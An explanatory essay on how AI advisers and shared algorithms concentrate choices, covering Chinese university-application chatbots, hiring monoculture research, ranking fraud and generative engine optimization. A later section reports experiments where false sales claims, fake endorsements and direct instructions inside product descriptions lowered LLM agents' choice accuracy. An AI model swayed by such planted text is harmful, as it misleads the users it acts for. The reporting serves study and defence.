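Small quotas make cut-offs even harder to interpret. In 2026, the highest science cut-off in Hunan belonged to a computing group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, ahead of Tsinghua and Peking, the country's two most famous universities. The group had one place for the whole province, so a single applicant determined the cut-off. A jump in a cut-off like that doesn't show that many people applied. But with so few places, even a few top scorers following the same advice could cause real disappointment, and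 the unusual cut-off would then become part of the data behind next year's advice.

A better test would compare similar programmes at the same level. Researchers could collect the tools' recommendations for a range of ranks before the deadline, then check whether the programmes recommended most often became harder to enter than close substitutes that the tools left out. Provincial exam authorities hold the submitted lists, so they could check directly whether candidates with similar scores now submit more similar lists than they did before the tools became popular.

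### What families without consultants gained

The tools have also reached people who had very little advice before. *How AI is changing the way China's students select a university degree* (He, 2026), a South China Morning Post article, quotes a ride-hailing driver in Guangzhou who could not afford a consultant. His son grew up in Shanxi, in the north, and hoped to study in Shenzhen, about 1,700 kilometres away. "Before, we only knew about universities near home," the driver said. Chatbots showed the family which programmes across the country the son's score could get him into.

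Many such families can't afford good consultants. 版君 reports prices of 12,999 to 18,999 yuan for one-to-one advice at the top of the market, and 3,000 to 5,000 yuan even from new agencies in small towns. A student from a mountain village in Guizhou told Nanfang+ that she had felt lost with the thick official handbook until an AI tool helped her assess her interests and narrow down universities. She is now in her third year of chemical engineering at Nankai, a leading university.

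These are individual stories, and two of the outlets were reporting on products whose makers had an interest in telling such stories. But they point to a weakness in the case against the tools. Families who know only the universities near home already crowd into the same few choices, and a teacher who repeats what worked for last year's class gives every student the same advice. An assistant that shows applicants programmes elsewhere could spread them more widely and fill places that would otherwise stay empty.

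But the assistant can't create places at the most popular universities. If the driver's son gets into a programme in Shenzhen, another applicant from Shanxi does not. That may well be fairer than a system in which only families with money or contacts know about the programme. Whether it also reduces crowding depends on where the assistant advises the next thousand families to apply, and many of them already want Shenzhen.

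## When the same people or options are passed over everywhere

Advice that sends too many applicants to five programmes also sends too few to the other 15. An option that every assistant leaves out loses customers everywhere at once, like a job applicant whom every employer's software screens out. Researchers know more about job applicants, because hiring leaves records of who applied and who got through. Some of their findings also apply to advice, but others depend on features of hiring that advice doesn't share.

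### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hires

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that employers can end up hiring worse people when they all switch to the same, more accurate algorithm for judging applicants, even if it works as intended.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of applicants, one outstanding and the rest equally ordinary. Each firm's own recruiters identify the outstanding applicant half the time and otherwise rank her last. A shared algorithm identifies her 70% of the time. The firms hire one after the other, in random order, and their recruiters make mistakes independently of each other and of the algorithm. The table shows one firm's chance of hiring her.

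| | Other firm uses its recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its recruiters | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

The 52.5% is an average of two cases. A firm using the algorithm has a 70% chance of hiring her if it picks first, but only 35% if it picks second, because the other firm's recruiters will already have hired her half the time.

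Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 35% chance of hiring her, compared with 37.5% if both had kept their recruiters. The chance that anyone hires her falls from 75% to 70%, because two recruiters who each have an independent 50% chance of picking her are more likely to find her than one shared algorithm with a 70% chance.

This happens only if the algorithm is slightly better than the recruiters. If it recognised her more than 75% of the time, the firms would be better off sharing it. If it recognised her less than about 67% of the time, a firm whose rival used it would do better to keep its own recruiters.

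Kleinberg and Raghavan's model is more general, with full rankings of candidates who differ in value. Their theorem needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top choice in either must be better, on average, than the second choice in the same ranking. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then however good the recruiters are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though they would do better overall if both kept using recruiters. The first condition also implies, oddly, that a committee that has hired its favourite and needs one more person would do better to rank the remaining candidates afresh than to take the runner-up.

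The conditions always hold in one standard model of ranking errors, where rankings that put more pairs of candidates in the wrong order are less likely. In another standard model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. In a third, a firm choosing among 15 candidates can gain by using the same ranking as its rival.

The losses in the worked cases are small. In one example with three candidates, the firms' combined result is about 4% worse than with independent recruiters. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Kleinberg and Raghavan also point out that when candidates cost more than they produce, sharing an algorithm can turn an overall gain into a loss. But *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives an upper limit on how much a hiring market of this kind can lose, and concludes that shared algorithms don't seem to pose a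 grave risk to overall welfare.

### Measuring who gets rejected by everyone

A small average loss for employers can still be a large one for particular applicants. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure this, which they call outcome homogenization:

outcome homogenization = share of people whom every decision-maker rejects / (rejection rate 1 × rejection rate 2 × … × rejection rate k)

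The denominator is the share of people whom all k decision-makers would reject if they decided independently. Suppose three employers each reject half of the same 1,000 applicants. If they decided independently, 125 people would be expected to get three rejections. If 250 people do, the measure is 2. If the employers make identical decisions, 500 people get three rejections and the measure is 4. Dividing by the expected rate matters because strict employers reject many of the same people by chance. If each rejected 80% of applicants, 512 people would be expected to get three rejections even with independent decisions.

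A value above 1 means that decisions agree more than they would by chance, but the decisions may still be right. For example, three hospitals hiring surgeons should all reject anyone without a medical degree.

Bommasani and colleagues used the measure to test whether models built from the same parts fail the same people, counting wrong predictions rather than rejections as failures. They trained models on German credit records and US census data to predict outcomes such as whether someone had a job or health insurance. In some runs, the models for different tasks learned from the same people's records, and in others from different people in the same population. Sharing the training data generally raised the measure, but the gap closed as the datasets grew. The models' overall error rates were almost identical either way, so checking each model's accuracy would have missed the difference.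 Comparing racial groups could have missed it too, because failures were concentrated much more on certain individuals than on certain groups.

Sharing a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many specific tasks, had mixed results. In tests on photographs, models built on the same foundation model were less likely to fail the same people than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suspect that the foundation model's broad training kept it from picking up quirks of that collection of photographs. In tests on text, failures overlapped most when the researchers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of it.

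### Millions of applicants, one screening company

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the first large-scale evidence from real hiring decisions. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for employers. The records cover about 3.4 million applicants and 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

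Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that are meant to measure traits such as planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those above 0.5. On average it recommends 58% of applications, and employers usually reject the rest without human review. Applicants can play the games only once every 330 days, so every employer they apply to in that time uses the same results. In 42 cases, different employers used the same model, so an applicant could receive the same score from two assessments that appeared to be separate.

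Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations. If each position had independently rejected 42% of its applicants, about 3% would have got none. Of those who applied to ten, 4% got none, compared with about one in 6,000 by the same rough calculation. The researchers' own comparison uses each position's actual rejection rate. At every number of applications they examined, systemic rejection was more common than it would have been if the positions had rejected people independently.

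Some of these applicants might have applied for the wrong jobs. To test this, the researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant, though a recommendation only puts the application in front of a recruiter. Because nobody applies for 495 jobs, the researchers also simulated a narrower search, limited to models that had assessed some of the same people as the applicant's original models. In that search, applicants would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

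The records also show racial differences that are not visible in the overall figures. Under US guidelines, investigators may look for discrimination when one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the most-selected group's and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions combined, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which is well within the four-fifths limit. But when the researchers checked each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

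Most people in the data applied only once through pymetrics, so the 4% describes a small group of persistent applicants. The researchers also had no measure of how good anyone would have been at the job, so some people may have failed everywhere because they were poor candidates for every job they applied to.

To show that ordinary hiring doesn't have this pattern, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large US firms. The number of applicants rejected by every firm was close to what independent decisions would produce. The experiment's design weakens this comparison, because Kline and colleagues made the applicants equally appealing apart from traits such as race and age, which gave the firms little reason to agree on whom to reject. Firms that judge real applicants separately would presumably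 agree more.

The pymetrics data end in 2022, and the models scored games rather than CVs. The data show that one supplier's models can reject the same people at many employers, but they aren't evidence about language models.

### Different language models, similar mistakes

Employers that use language models from different companies may not get independent opinions, because the models can make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong answers. The more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes overlapped, even if they came from different companies.

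The researchers then simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions. Twenty firms advertised the same job. Each used a randomly assigned language model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview. If each firm had chosen at random, the figure would have been 0.75 to the 20th power, or 0.3%.

Twenty perfect recruiters would all choose the same top quarter of applicants and leave the other 75% without an interview, so the gap between 20% and 0.3% doesn't measure how many people the models treated wrongly. A single shared model would also leave out 75%, whether or not it chose well. Using a variety of models therefore helped a good deal, but it fell far short of giving each applicant 20 independent chances. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and today's models may overlap more if more accurate models still tend to share more mistakes.

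In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) looked at where this agreement comes from and whom it affects. They tested ten openly available models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Each model chose which of two invented applicants to call for an interview, in 76 occupations. The researchers repeated each comparison after changing one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, gender or age. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually chose the other person.

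Post-training raised the excluded share from 5.6% to 17.3%. If each model had decided by coin toss, the share would have been about 1%. Much of the increase may reflect better judgement, because the post-trained models' choices depended more on how well an applicant's skills and experience matched the job. But after post-training, the excluded share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, and age accounted for most of the difference. The average was 20.1% for the older applicants and 14.5% for the younger ones.

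Applicants in the two age groups had the same skills and work history, so the models may have been reacting partly to how short the older applicants' records were for their age. The models were also fairly small, and leading commercial ones may behave differently. Still, the ten models came from ten different developers, and eight of them shifted against older applicants during post-training. So an older applicant would gain less than she might hope from applying to firms that use different models.

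### When the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that shared algorithms do less harm than these findings suggest. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs and employers fill every vacancy, ten people go without a job, however employers choose. When employers share one ranking and the first hires its top choice, its second choice becomes the next employer's first choice. Sharing an algorithm therefore changes only which ten people go without a job. Kim and colleagues' 20% figure depends on each firm interviewing a fixed quarter of applicants and never going further down its list.

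A single biased algorithm can shut out a whole group, but Hedden and Raghavan show that 90 separate algorithms can do so too, even if none of them ranks that group last. Someone whom all 90 rank second can still end up without a job if every employer has a different favourite. Which system is riskier depends on the algorithms. Sharing one guarantees that a group loses out if every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, but if none of them does, it guarantees that no group is shut out completely.

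Separate algorithms also don't guarantee that different people lose out each year. Suppose two firms each hire one person, and one ranks the candidates A, B, C while the other ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, leaving B without a job. If both rankings reverse the next year, B is still left out. If the firms shared a single ranking, the person without a job would change whenever the person ranked last changed.

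Gaming is also a concern with both shared and separate algorithms. If every employer uses the same algorithm, tricks that raise an applicant's score are worth more because they work everywhere. But applicants can also game separate algorithms by picking one employer and learning to beat its test. A shared algorithm that averaged many different assessments might be harder to game than either.

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) shows that a shared algorithm can help applicants. In its model, each employer estimates an applicant's quality with some random error, and hires those who score above a cut-off and prefer it to their other offers. If employers share one algorithm, anyone who passes at one passes at all, so every successful applicant gets her favourite employer. If employers judge separately, applicants have many chances of a lucky score, so the cut-off must be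 higher to keep the number of hires the same. An applicant may then pass only at an employer she likes less.

When employers share one model, the applicants who lose out are strong ones who happen to get one bad score. If many employers judged applicants separately, at least one would almost certainly recognise them, provided large scoring errors are rare. If large errors are common, an applicant's best score is mostly luck, and separate judgement by many employers comes close to hiring at random.

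A shared algorithm also reduces the advantage of applying widely, because a second application gets the same score as the first. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job when all firms used one model, but increased it about sevenfold when firms chose at random. Some people can also send the 25 applications that a pymetrics applicant might need more easily than others can. Peng and Garg cite figures from the Common App, a shared application form for US colleges, showing that students who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private school.

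### Whether everyone had a chance

Kathleen Creel, a philosopher who co-wrote both the 2022 paper and the pymetrics study, responds to the argument about fixed jobs in a manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan discuss. Creel argues that it matters who had a chance, as well as who got a job. Having a chance, for Creel, means getting a score that guarantees that a person will consider the application. People whom every employer's software screens out could reasonably object to the whole system if a cheap and workable alternative, such as some randomness in screening, would give more people a chance. This argument applies even if the number of jobs stays the same, because two systems might each leave ten people unemployed while one gives many more applicants a chance.

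Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the title when the season began. They also doubt that a hearing is worth much to someone who doesn't get the job and may never learn that a recruiter read the application. Fairness may require equal chances for people with equal claims, but some applicants are better qualified than others. Even if the ideal were a 90% chance for one applicant and 10% for another, giving them 100% and 0% would be closer to it than giving them 50% each.

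The reply works only if the algorithm can identify the stronger applicant, and near a cut-off it may not be able to. A pymetrics model recommends someone who scores 0.51 and rejects someone who scores 0.49, but Bommasani and colleagues had no evidence that such a gap predicts performance at work. Creel's argument is strongest for these applicants, because every employer using that model considers one and rejects the other even though their claims are practically equal.

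### What nobody finds out

Hedden and Raghavan are more worried about lost information. Separate recruiters notice different things, and a market that uses all their judgements can pick better people than a market that relies on just one. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, separate judgements produced better hires than an equally accurate shared algorithm. But a shared algorithm that averaged all the separate judgements did slightly better than both.

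Building such an algorithm may be impractical, because somebody would have to keep collecting the opinions of all the recruiters it was supposed to replace. But the advantage of separate judgement is probably smaller in practice than in the simulations, which assume independent errors even though human recruiters share prejudices and language models share mistakes. Employers also have a reason to look for information their rivals lack, since it could lead them to good people the shared algorithm misses.

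Hedden and Raghavan find lost exploration perhaps the most compelling objection. Suppose a town has two restaurants, and everyone goes to the one with the better record so far. If the better restaurant has a bad first week, people stop going, and nobody learns that the week was a fluke. If the town were divided into several groups that didn't share their experiences, there would be a better chance that at least one group kept going and found out. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a society that pools its experience is more likely than a divided one to be wrong about which option is best, assuming everyone always picks whatever looks best at the time.

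Hiring limits the problem, because firms can't all employ the same person. Most have to hire someone further down the list, and so they find out how good other people are. When Hedden and Raghavan simulated 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates, firms that judged separately still made better hires than firms that shared a single ordinary algorithm. The best hires again came from an algorithm that pooled everyone's initial information.

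### From applicants to options

An option that no assistant recommends is much like an applicant whom no firm interviews. In Malthouse and colleagues' tests, no assistant recommended Craftsman drills. Some omissions like this would happen even if the models had nothing in common. Suppose there are 20 comparable brands, and each of six models always names five of them. If the models choose independently, the chance that all six leave out a particular brand is 0.75 to the sixth power, or 18%, so on average three or four brands will be missing from every list. The five brands that appeared in every drill list are better evidence that the models agree, because independent choices would almost never produce that much overlap.

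The argument about fixed jobs relies on the fact that ninety firms can't all hire the same applicant. It doesn't apply to most products, because a million people can buy the same drill without any of them having to choose another brand. Hedden and Raghavan accept this point for film awards, where every jury could honour the same actor, but they expect competition to prevent it because nobody would watch a second ceremony with the same winners. Competition between assistants may be less effective, since someone who asks only one assistant won't notice that the others would have given the same answer.

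Colleges and family doctors are closer to the hiring case because they have limited places. A college that no assistant recommends may still fill up, though often with students who wanted to go elsewhere.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's result has little bearing on products in plentiful supply. In their model, the second firm does worse because the first has already hired the best candidate, whereas two shoppers can both buy the best drill. But their model also assumes that a candidate is worth the same to every firm, and a college's value differs from student to student. A shared default can therefore do harm even when it is right about quality, as it did to the 600 students who were better suited to college B.

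Users also have more control than screened applicants, because they can ask about a missing brand by name or describe what they need. But describing the need helped Craftsman much more than L.L.Bean.

Creel's argument applies to people, so it doesn't extend to a brand of drill, which has no claim to a fair chance. A newly qualified family doctor might have such a claim if every AI assistant in town recommends someone else and patients rarely look further.

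The exploration argument applies best here, because it concerns choices that any number of people can make. Hedden and Raghavan's examples include an AI agent looking for the best Mexican restaurant or mid-sized SUV. Few people want to buy a car that is probably worse so that later buyers can learn from it. An assistant that serves each user as well as it can may therefore never gather evidence that a neglected option is better. Random variation in its answers would produce some of that evidence, as would people who ignore its advice. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that a small share of people who like to take risks can be enough.

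## How institutions and sellers game rankings and assistants

If no assistant recommends a drill maker's brand, the company can make a better drill or change how its existing drill appears to assistants. The second response is gaming, which means raising a score or visibility without improving what the score is meant to reflect.

### When gaming pays

In the basic model of strategic response, a seller makes a change when the gain exceeds the cost:

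people who follow the source × extra share of them who buy × profit per sale > cost of the change

Suppose 200,000 people buy a drill each year, and one maker earns $20 on each drill it sells. Tailoring its product pages to one adviser's priorities costs $30,000 and wins over 1% of that adviser's followers. If the buyers are split evenly among 20 advisers with different priorities, each adviser has 10,000 followers, so the work brings in 100 sales, or $2,000, which doesn't cover the cost. If all 200,000 ask the same assistant, the work brings in 2,000 sales, or $40,000, and the maker comes out $10,000 ahead.

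The gain from a trick depends on how many people it reaches. If one rewrite worked on all 20 advisers, it would again be worth $40,000. So if rival companies' assistants favour the same things, they attract almost as much gaming as a single dominant assistant would.

A large audience can also make real improvements profitable, provided the assistant detects them. Suppose a better motor would win the same 1% of buyers but cost $100,000. With 200,000 buyers, the gain is $40,000, which covers the $30,000 rewrite of the maker's pages but not the motor. With a million buyers, the gain is $200,000, so the motor would be profitable too, but the rewrite is still the cheaper way to get those sales. But rivals can copy the rewrite. If ten makers each spend $30,000, the recommendations may end up unchanged, and any maker that stops risks falling behind.

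Gaming is most tempting near a cut-off. Espeland and Sauder studied law school rankings for their book *Engines of Anxiety* and saw the greatest pressure at schools that could rank either 49th or 51st, according to the education site GSRA (2016). An assistant that names five brands creates a sharper cut-off between fifth and sixth place, although the company behind the sixth brand may not know how close it is.

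### False figures at Columbia and Temple

The easiest way to raise a score is to misreport the data behind it. In the 2022 U.S. News national university rankings, 80% of the score came from figures the universities had collected themselves. Columbia University tied for second place, up from 18th in 1988, and Thaddeus (2022), a mathematics professor there, decided to check why. In *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking*, he compared the figures Columbia had given the magazine with information it had made public elsewhere.

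Columbia reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students, the best figure in the top 100. Thaddeus counted enrolments in the online course directory and estimated the true share at between about 63% and 67%. Columbia also reported that 96.5% of its non-medical faculty worked full time, but the numbers it filed with the federal government implied 74.1%, the lowest in the top 100. It claimed that 100% of its faculty had the highest degree in their field, although about 69 of them did not, including a Nobel laureate. Rivals that accurately reported 91% or 94% scored lower on that measure.

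Columbia withheld its data from the next ranking and later admitted to "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies" for class size and faculty degrees, according to the television station KTVZ. U.S. News then moved it from 2nd to 18th (The Hill, *The scandal facing college ranking lists, explained*). Thaddeus trusted the new rank no more than the old one, and told a reporter that it would be "ridiculous" to conclude that Columbia was worse than Cornell but better than Berkeley (Fortune, *Columbia University ranking scandal raises questions over sky-high value of Ivy League*, 2022). In 2025 Columbia agreed to pay $9 million to settle a lawsuit covering about 22,000 former students, Stempel reported for Reuters. If all of them applied, each would get about $273 after likely legal fees (TaxProf Blog, *Columbia Settles Class Action Lawsuit Over Its Submission of Incorrect Data*, 2025).

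Moshe Porat, dean of Temple University's business school in Philadelphia until 2018, was convicted of conspiring with a professor and another employee to send U.S. News false figures about its MBA programmes, including how many students had taken the admissions test. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Temple Business School Dean Sentenced to Over One Year in Prison* reports that, with the false figures, the online MBA ranked first in the country four years in a row and the part-time MBA climbed from 53rd in 2014 to 7th in 2017. Enrolment grew sharply, bringing in millions of dollars a year in extra tuition.

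A federal court convicted Porat of fraud in November 2021, in what Times Higher Education's *Temple business school dean convicted of falsifying rankings* (2021) calls the first trial of its kind. The court sentenced him to 14 months in prison and fined him $250,000. Prosecution makes lying riskier, but U.S. News had relied on the school's word, and the false figures had already helped the school in four annual rankings.

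### Law schools that hired their own graduates

Institutions can game rankings without reporting false figures. For years, U.S. News gave law schools the same credit for a graduate's job whether the school paid for it or a law firm did. Schools paid for 520 full-time, long-term legal jobs for the class of 2012 and 833 for the class of 2014, according to Above the Law's *Law Schools and the Cynicism of Disappearing Jobs* (2016).

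The American Bar Association exposed the practice by publishing which jobs the schools funded. In 2014, The Economist pointed out that the ranking did not use this information, as IAALS's *Job Placement for Law Grads* noted at the time. U.S. News cited the article when it announced that it would give these jobs less weight, according to JD Journal (2015). The number of these jobs then fell to 397 for the class of 2015. George Washington University went from 78 to six, and Emory from 52 to none.

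Above the Law took this as compelling, though circumstantial, evidence of cynicism. Jerry Organ, a law professor, found that the way schools classified the jobs partly explained the drop. School-funded short-term legal jobs rose from 184 to 277 in the same year, so the total fell by about a third rather than half. That is still a large drop for one year, and it came just after the reward shrank.

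Such a job can also benefit the graduate, as with the public-interest fellowships that regained full credit after the boycott. A formula has to count identical fellowships the same way, whether a school created them to help graduates or to raise its rank. The new formula gives employment more weight, so schools have more reason to fund both kinds.

Law schools also changed what they counted as a job. In Good Authority's *Law school administrators would like al-Qaeda to go after U.S. News* (2016), Espeland and Sauder explain that schools had typically counted only jobs in law, until some noticed that nobody had defined "employed". Those schools began counting graduates who drove taxis or served fast food. Other schools did the same when their own ranks dropped, even if they thought the new figures were less useful. Many ended up reporting employment close to 100%, so applicants could learn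 almost nothing from the figures. U.S. News and the bar association later tightened their rules, but Sauder told GSRA that people find ways around each improvement.

### What sellers can change about an assistant's answer

Anyone who wants to influence an assistant has to do it through the text it reads, because it has no survey for a college to fill in. During training, a model learns about brands and colleges from text that is mostly outside their control. When it searches the web, sellers may have written some of the pages it retrieves. A shopping agent also reads product descriptions, which sellers usually write. Changing a description can affect the next purchase, while new training text has no effect until the developer trains another model on it.

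*GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and Murahari, 2023) introduced the term generative engine optimization for rewriting pages to make them more visible in AI answers. The researchers measured visibility by how much of an answer draws on a page and how early the page appears, and reported that rewriting could raise it by up to 40%. Their rewrites included adding statistics and citations, which could make a page more informative or merely more impressive.

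That 40% applies only once the assistant has found the page. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) notes that most research in this field keeps the set of retrieved pages fixed, which isolates the effect of the rewriting. In practice, a page first has to compete with the rest of the web to be retrieved.

Rewriting a web page can raise its visibility in AI-generated answers while making those answers worse. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) therefore scores both the visibility of rewritten pages and the quality of the resulting answers, using measures such as relevance and faithfulness to the sources. A rewrite that raises visibility without improving the answers looks like gaming.

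### What works on current AI search

*What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) is the best recent test of the industry's advice, and it used real search results. Chen and Koudas collected 158,099 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI search engine Perplexity by repeating two sets of questions daily for 90 days, one about home internet in the United States and the other about small vendors of business software.

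Consultants often recommend adding frequently asked questions (FAQ), a summary box, an author's name or structured data, which is code that labels a page's contents for machines. The table shows how many more citations pages with each feature received in the home-internet answers. The right-hand column compares only pages on the same website.

| Practice | Across all websites | Within the same website |
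|---|---|---|
| FAQ block | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Structured data | +7.5% | −5.3% |
| Faster page (by one standard deviation) | +11.7% | −1.1% |

Only the figures in the middle column are statistically significant, and all of them are. The practices look effective because they are more common on websites that the engines cite often for other reasons. For example, FAQ blocks appeared on 43% of pages in the most-cited quarter of websites and 23% of those in the least-cited quarter. A consultant who compared successful pages with unsuccessful ones could honestly conclude that FAQ blocks work.

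Pages got more citations when their text closely matched the questions people asked. Among pages on the same website, those whose best-matching paragraph scored one standard deviation higher had 15.5% more citations. Matching these questions was the most reliable method in the study and also the least objectionable, because a company that answers its customers' questions clearly is improving its page.

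Page features explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations among pages of the same website. Whether ChatGPT's search retrieved a page explained 32%. ChatGPT rewrites each question into new searches, and the results rarely match Google's or Bing's, so a good Google ranking is a poor predictor of whether ChatGPT will find a page.

Success in getting cited can also be short-lived. In one study, about two thirds of the variation in citations among a website's pages was repeatable within any two-week period. Ten weeks later, ChatGPT's citations shared only 14% of their variation with the earlier period. The study used cheaper models available through APIs, so the consumer apps may behave differently.

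A citation may not bring many visitors. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) cites an analysis of 68,879 Google searches in which only 1% of users who saw an AI summary clicked a source it cited, while 15% of those who saw no summary clicked an ordinary result. A seller may therefore benefit more from having its brand named in the answer than from having its page cited. In Chen and Koudas's data, 46% of ChatGPT's brand mentions had no supporting page, so those mentions came from the model's training.

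### False claims in front of an agent

Sellers influence an agent most directly when it reads their product descriptions before choosing. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, tested whether misleading claims could make a model pick a worse option. In the shopping test, one product met all the customer's requirements and the others each missed one. They then added a claim, such as an endorsement or a high sales figure, to one of the worse products and checked whether the model still picked the best one.

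Claims of high sales lowered accuracy by 18.5 to 24.5 percentage points in all four leading models tested (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro). False endorsements had a smaller effect in shopping but a large one in recruitment, where Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 41.5%. Direct instructions to choose a product cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy in shopping from 86.5% to 40.5%. They failed on Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests that a newer model can resist one kind of manipulation and still be vulnerable to another.

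The claims worked because the options were close. In a further recruitment test with GPT-4o, the researchers made the best candidate better than the others on two of three criteria instead of one. Accuracy then stayed at 98% or higher whatever claim they added. A much worse product probably can't win this way, but many products on a real shortlist are nearly equal, so a small advantage can determine which one is chosen.

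A true sales figure can also be useful evidence, because a product that thousands of people have bought may well be reliable. But the agent can't easily check the number. Warning GPT-4o about misleading claims reduced the damage from sales claims in shopping from 19.5 points to 8.5, so a developer can make this kind of gaming less profitable but may not be able to stop it.

### How universities and companies are adapting

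Universities have begun to treat their visibility to AI assistants as part of recruitment. In *What Universities Must Do When AI Joins the College Search* (The EvoLLLution, September 2026), Vistasp Karbhari, an engineering professor at the University of Texas at Arlington, warns that an assistant can drop a university from a student's list before the university knows the student exists. He notes growing interest in "LLM visibility", the equivalent of search engine optimization for language models, and advises universities to monitor whether assistants recommend them and which qualities factor into the recommendations.

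Much of Karbhari's advice is to keep basic information accurate and consistent. Universities routinely publish conflicting information about tuition, admission requirements and transfer rules on different pages. This used to frustrate applicants, and it can now lead an assistant to misdescribe the university or leave it out. Correcting the information would help students even if assistants didn't recommend the university more often. The advice is based on Karbhari's experience as an academic rather than a test of what works, but unlike a marketing firm, Karbhari isn't selling a service to carry it out.

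Companies are getting similar help from a fast-growing optimization industry, though its most common advice failed in Chen and Koudas's comparison. Companies can also measure their own visibility with the software from Malthouse and colleagues' brand tests, which is free. A brand manager can use it to discover that customers with a particular need never hear about a suitable product. A company could also use the same measurements to tailor its marketing to the models without changing the product.

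### Whether secrecy prevents gaming

Institutions can often guess enough about a ranking's hidden weights to game it. U.S. News doesn't reveal how much weight it gives to each range of class sizes, which Thaddeus suggests may be meant to discourage gaming. Columbia could still tell that having more small classes would help its ranking.

The magazine also does not disclose some of the credit it gives to different kinds of law graduates' jobs, but outsiders publish projections of the employment ranking, as TaxProf Blog's *Preview of the 2024-2025 US News Law School Rankings* (2024) shows. Predicting the overall law school list has become "nearly a sport", according to ABA Journal's *Shake-up in US News' 2024 law school rankings*.

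Sellers can also probe an assistant by repeating and varying questions, as researchers do. Suppose a seller wants to test whether a new description would raise its chance of a recommendation from 30% to 40%. The seller would need about 350 answers with each description to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance, and about 8,400 with each to detect a rise from 30% to 32%. A program can collect either number of answers, but the larger test costs 24 times as much.

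Probing web search is harder because the sources keep changing. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) refers to an earlier comparison of Google's search products in which sources changed when researchers repeated a question or slightly reworded it. A seller may pay for a careful test whose result no longer holds a few weeks later. That makes precise gaming harder, but sellers can still easily spot broad preferences, such as the one for familiar brands.

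Secrecy also makes gaming harder to catch. Thaddeus could see that Columbia had climbed to second place, look up the measures behind its score and compare them with public records. If a college began to appear in twice as many AI answers, its rivals might not notice, and they would have no list of measures to check. They would also have trouble telling manipulation from an ordinary change in the model.

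### Who gains visibility

Advertising alone doesn't seem to get a brand into AI recommendations. In Malthouse and colleagues' tests, a brand's advertising spending added almost nothing to predictions of its prominence once the analysis included how often people searched for it and discussed it online. Advertising may still help indirectly, since a campaign might lead more people to search for a brand and discuss it online. That effect would appear in the analysis as an effect of the searches and discussion.

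Familiar brands have an advantage that is hard for newcomers to overcome. Chen and Koudas gave models products with identical facts, and changing only the brand names changed how ChatGPT ranked them. ChatGPT also added familiar brands to its own searches and preferred familiar websites. A company that is already famous can benefit from this without trying to influence an assistant.

Small sellers have a better chance when the assistant searches the web. The models had little built-in knowledge of the small software vendors in Chen and Koudas's second set of questions, and those vendors held a stable position in the answers only when the search found evidence about them. Clear pages that answer customers' questions may therefore help a little-known vendor more than a famous brand, which the model can name without searching.

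The same probably applies to colleges, although the study didn't include them. Karbhari warns that a regional university may be less visible than a famous one, even when it suits a student better, because people have written less about it. If it publishes its fees, transfer rules and evening timetable clearly, an assistant has a good chance of finding it for a student who asks for an affordable evening nursing degree nearby. The assistant is much less likely to find it for a student who asks only for "good colleges for nursing", because it can answer with colleges that appear often in its training data.

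## How recommendations feed back into later recommendations

A student who enrols at a college on an assistant's advice may review it online and name it in her job profile, and her fees will help pay for its staff and laboratories. The next model may then learn from text that mentions the college more often and more favourably, partly because the previous model recommended it.

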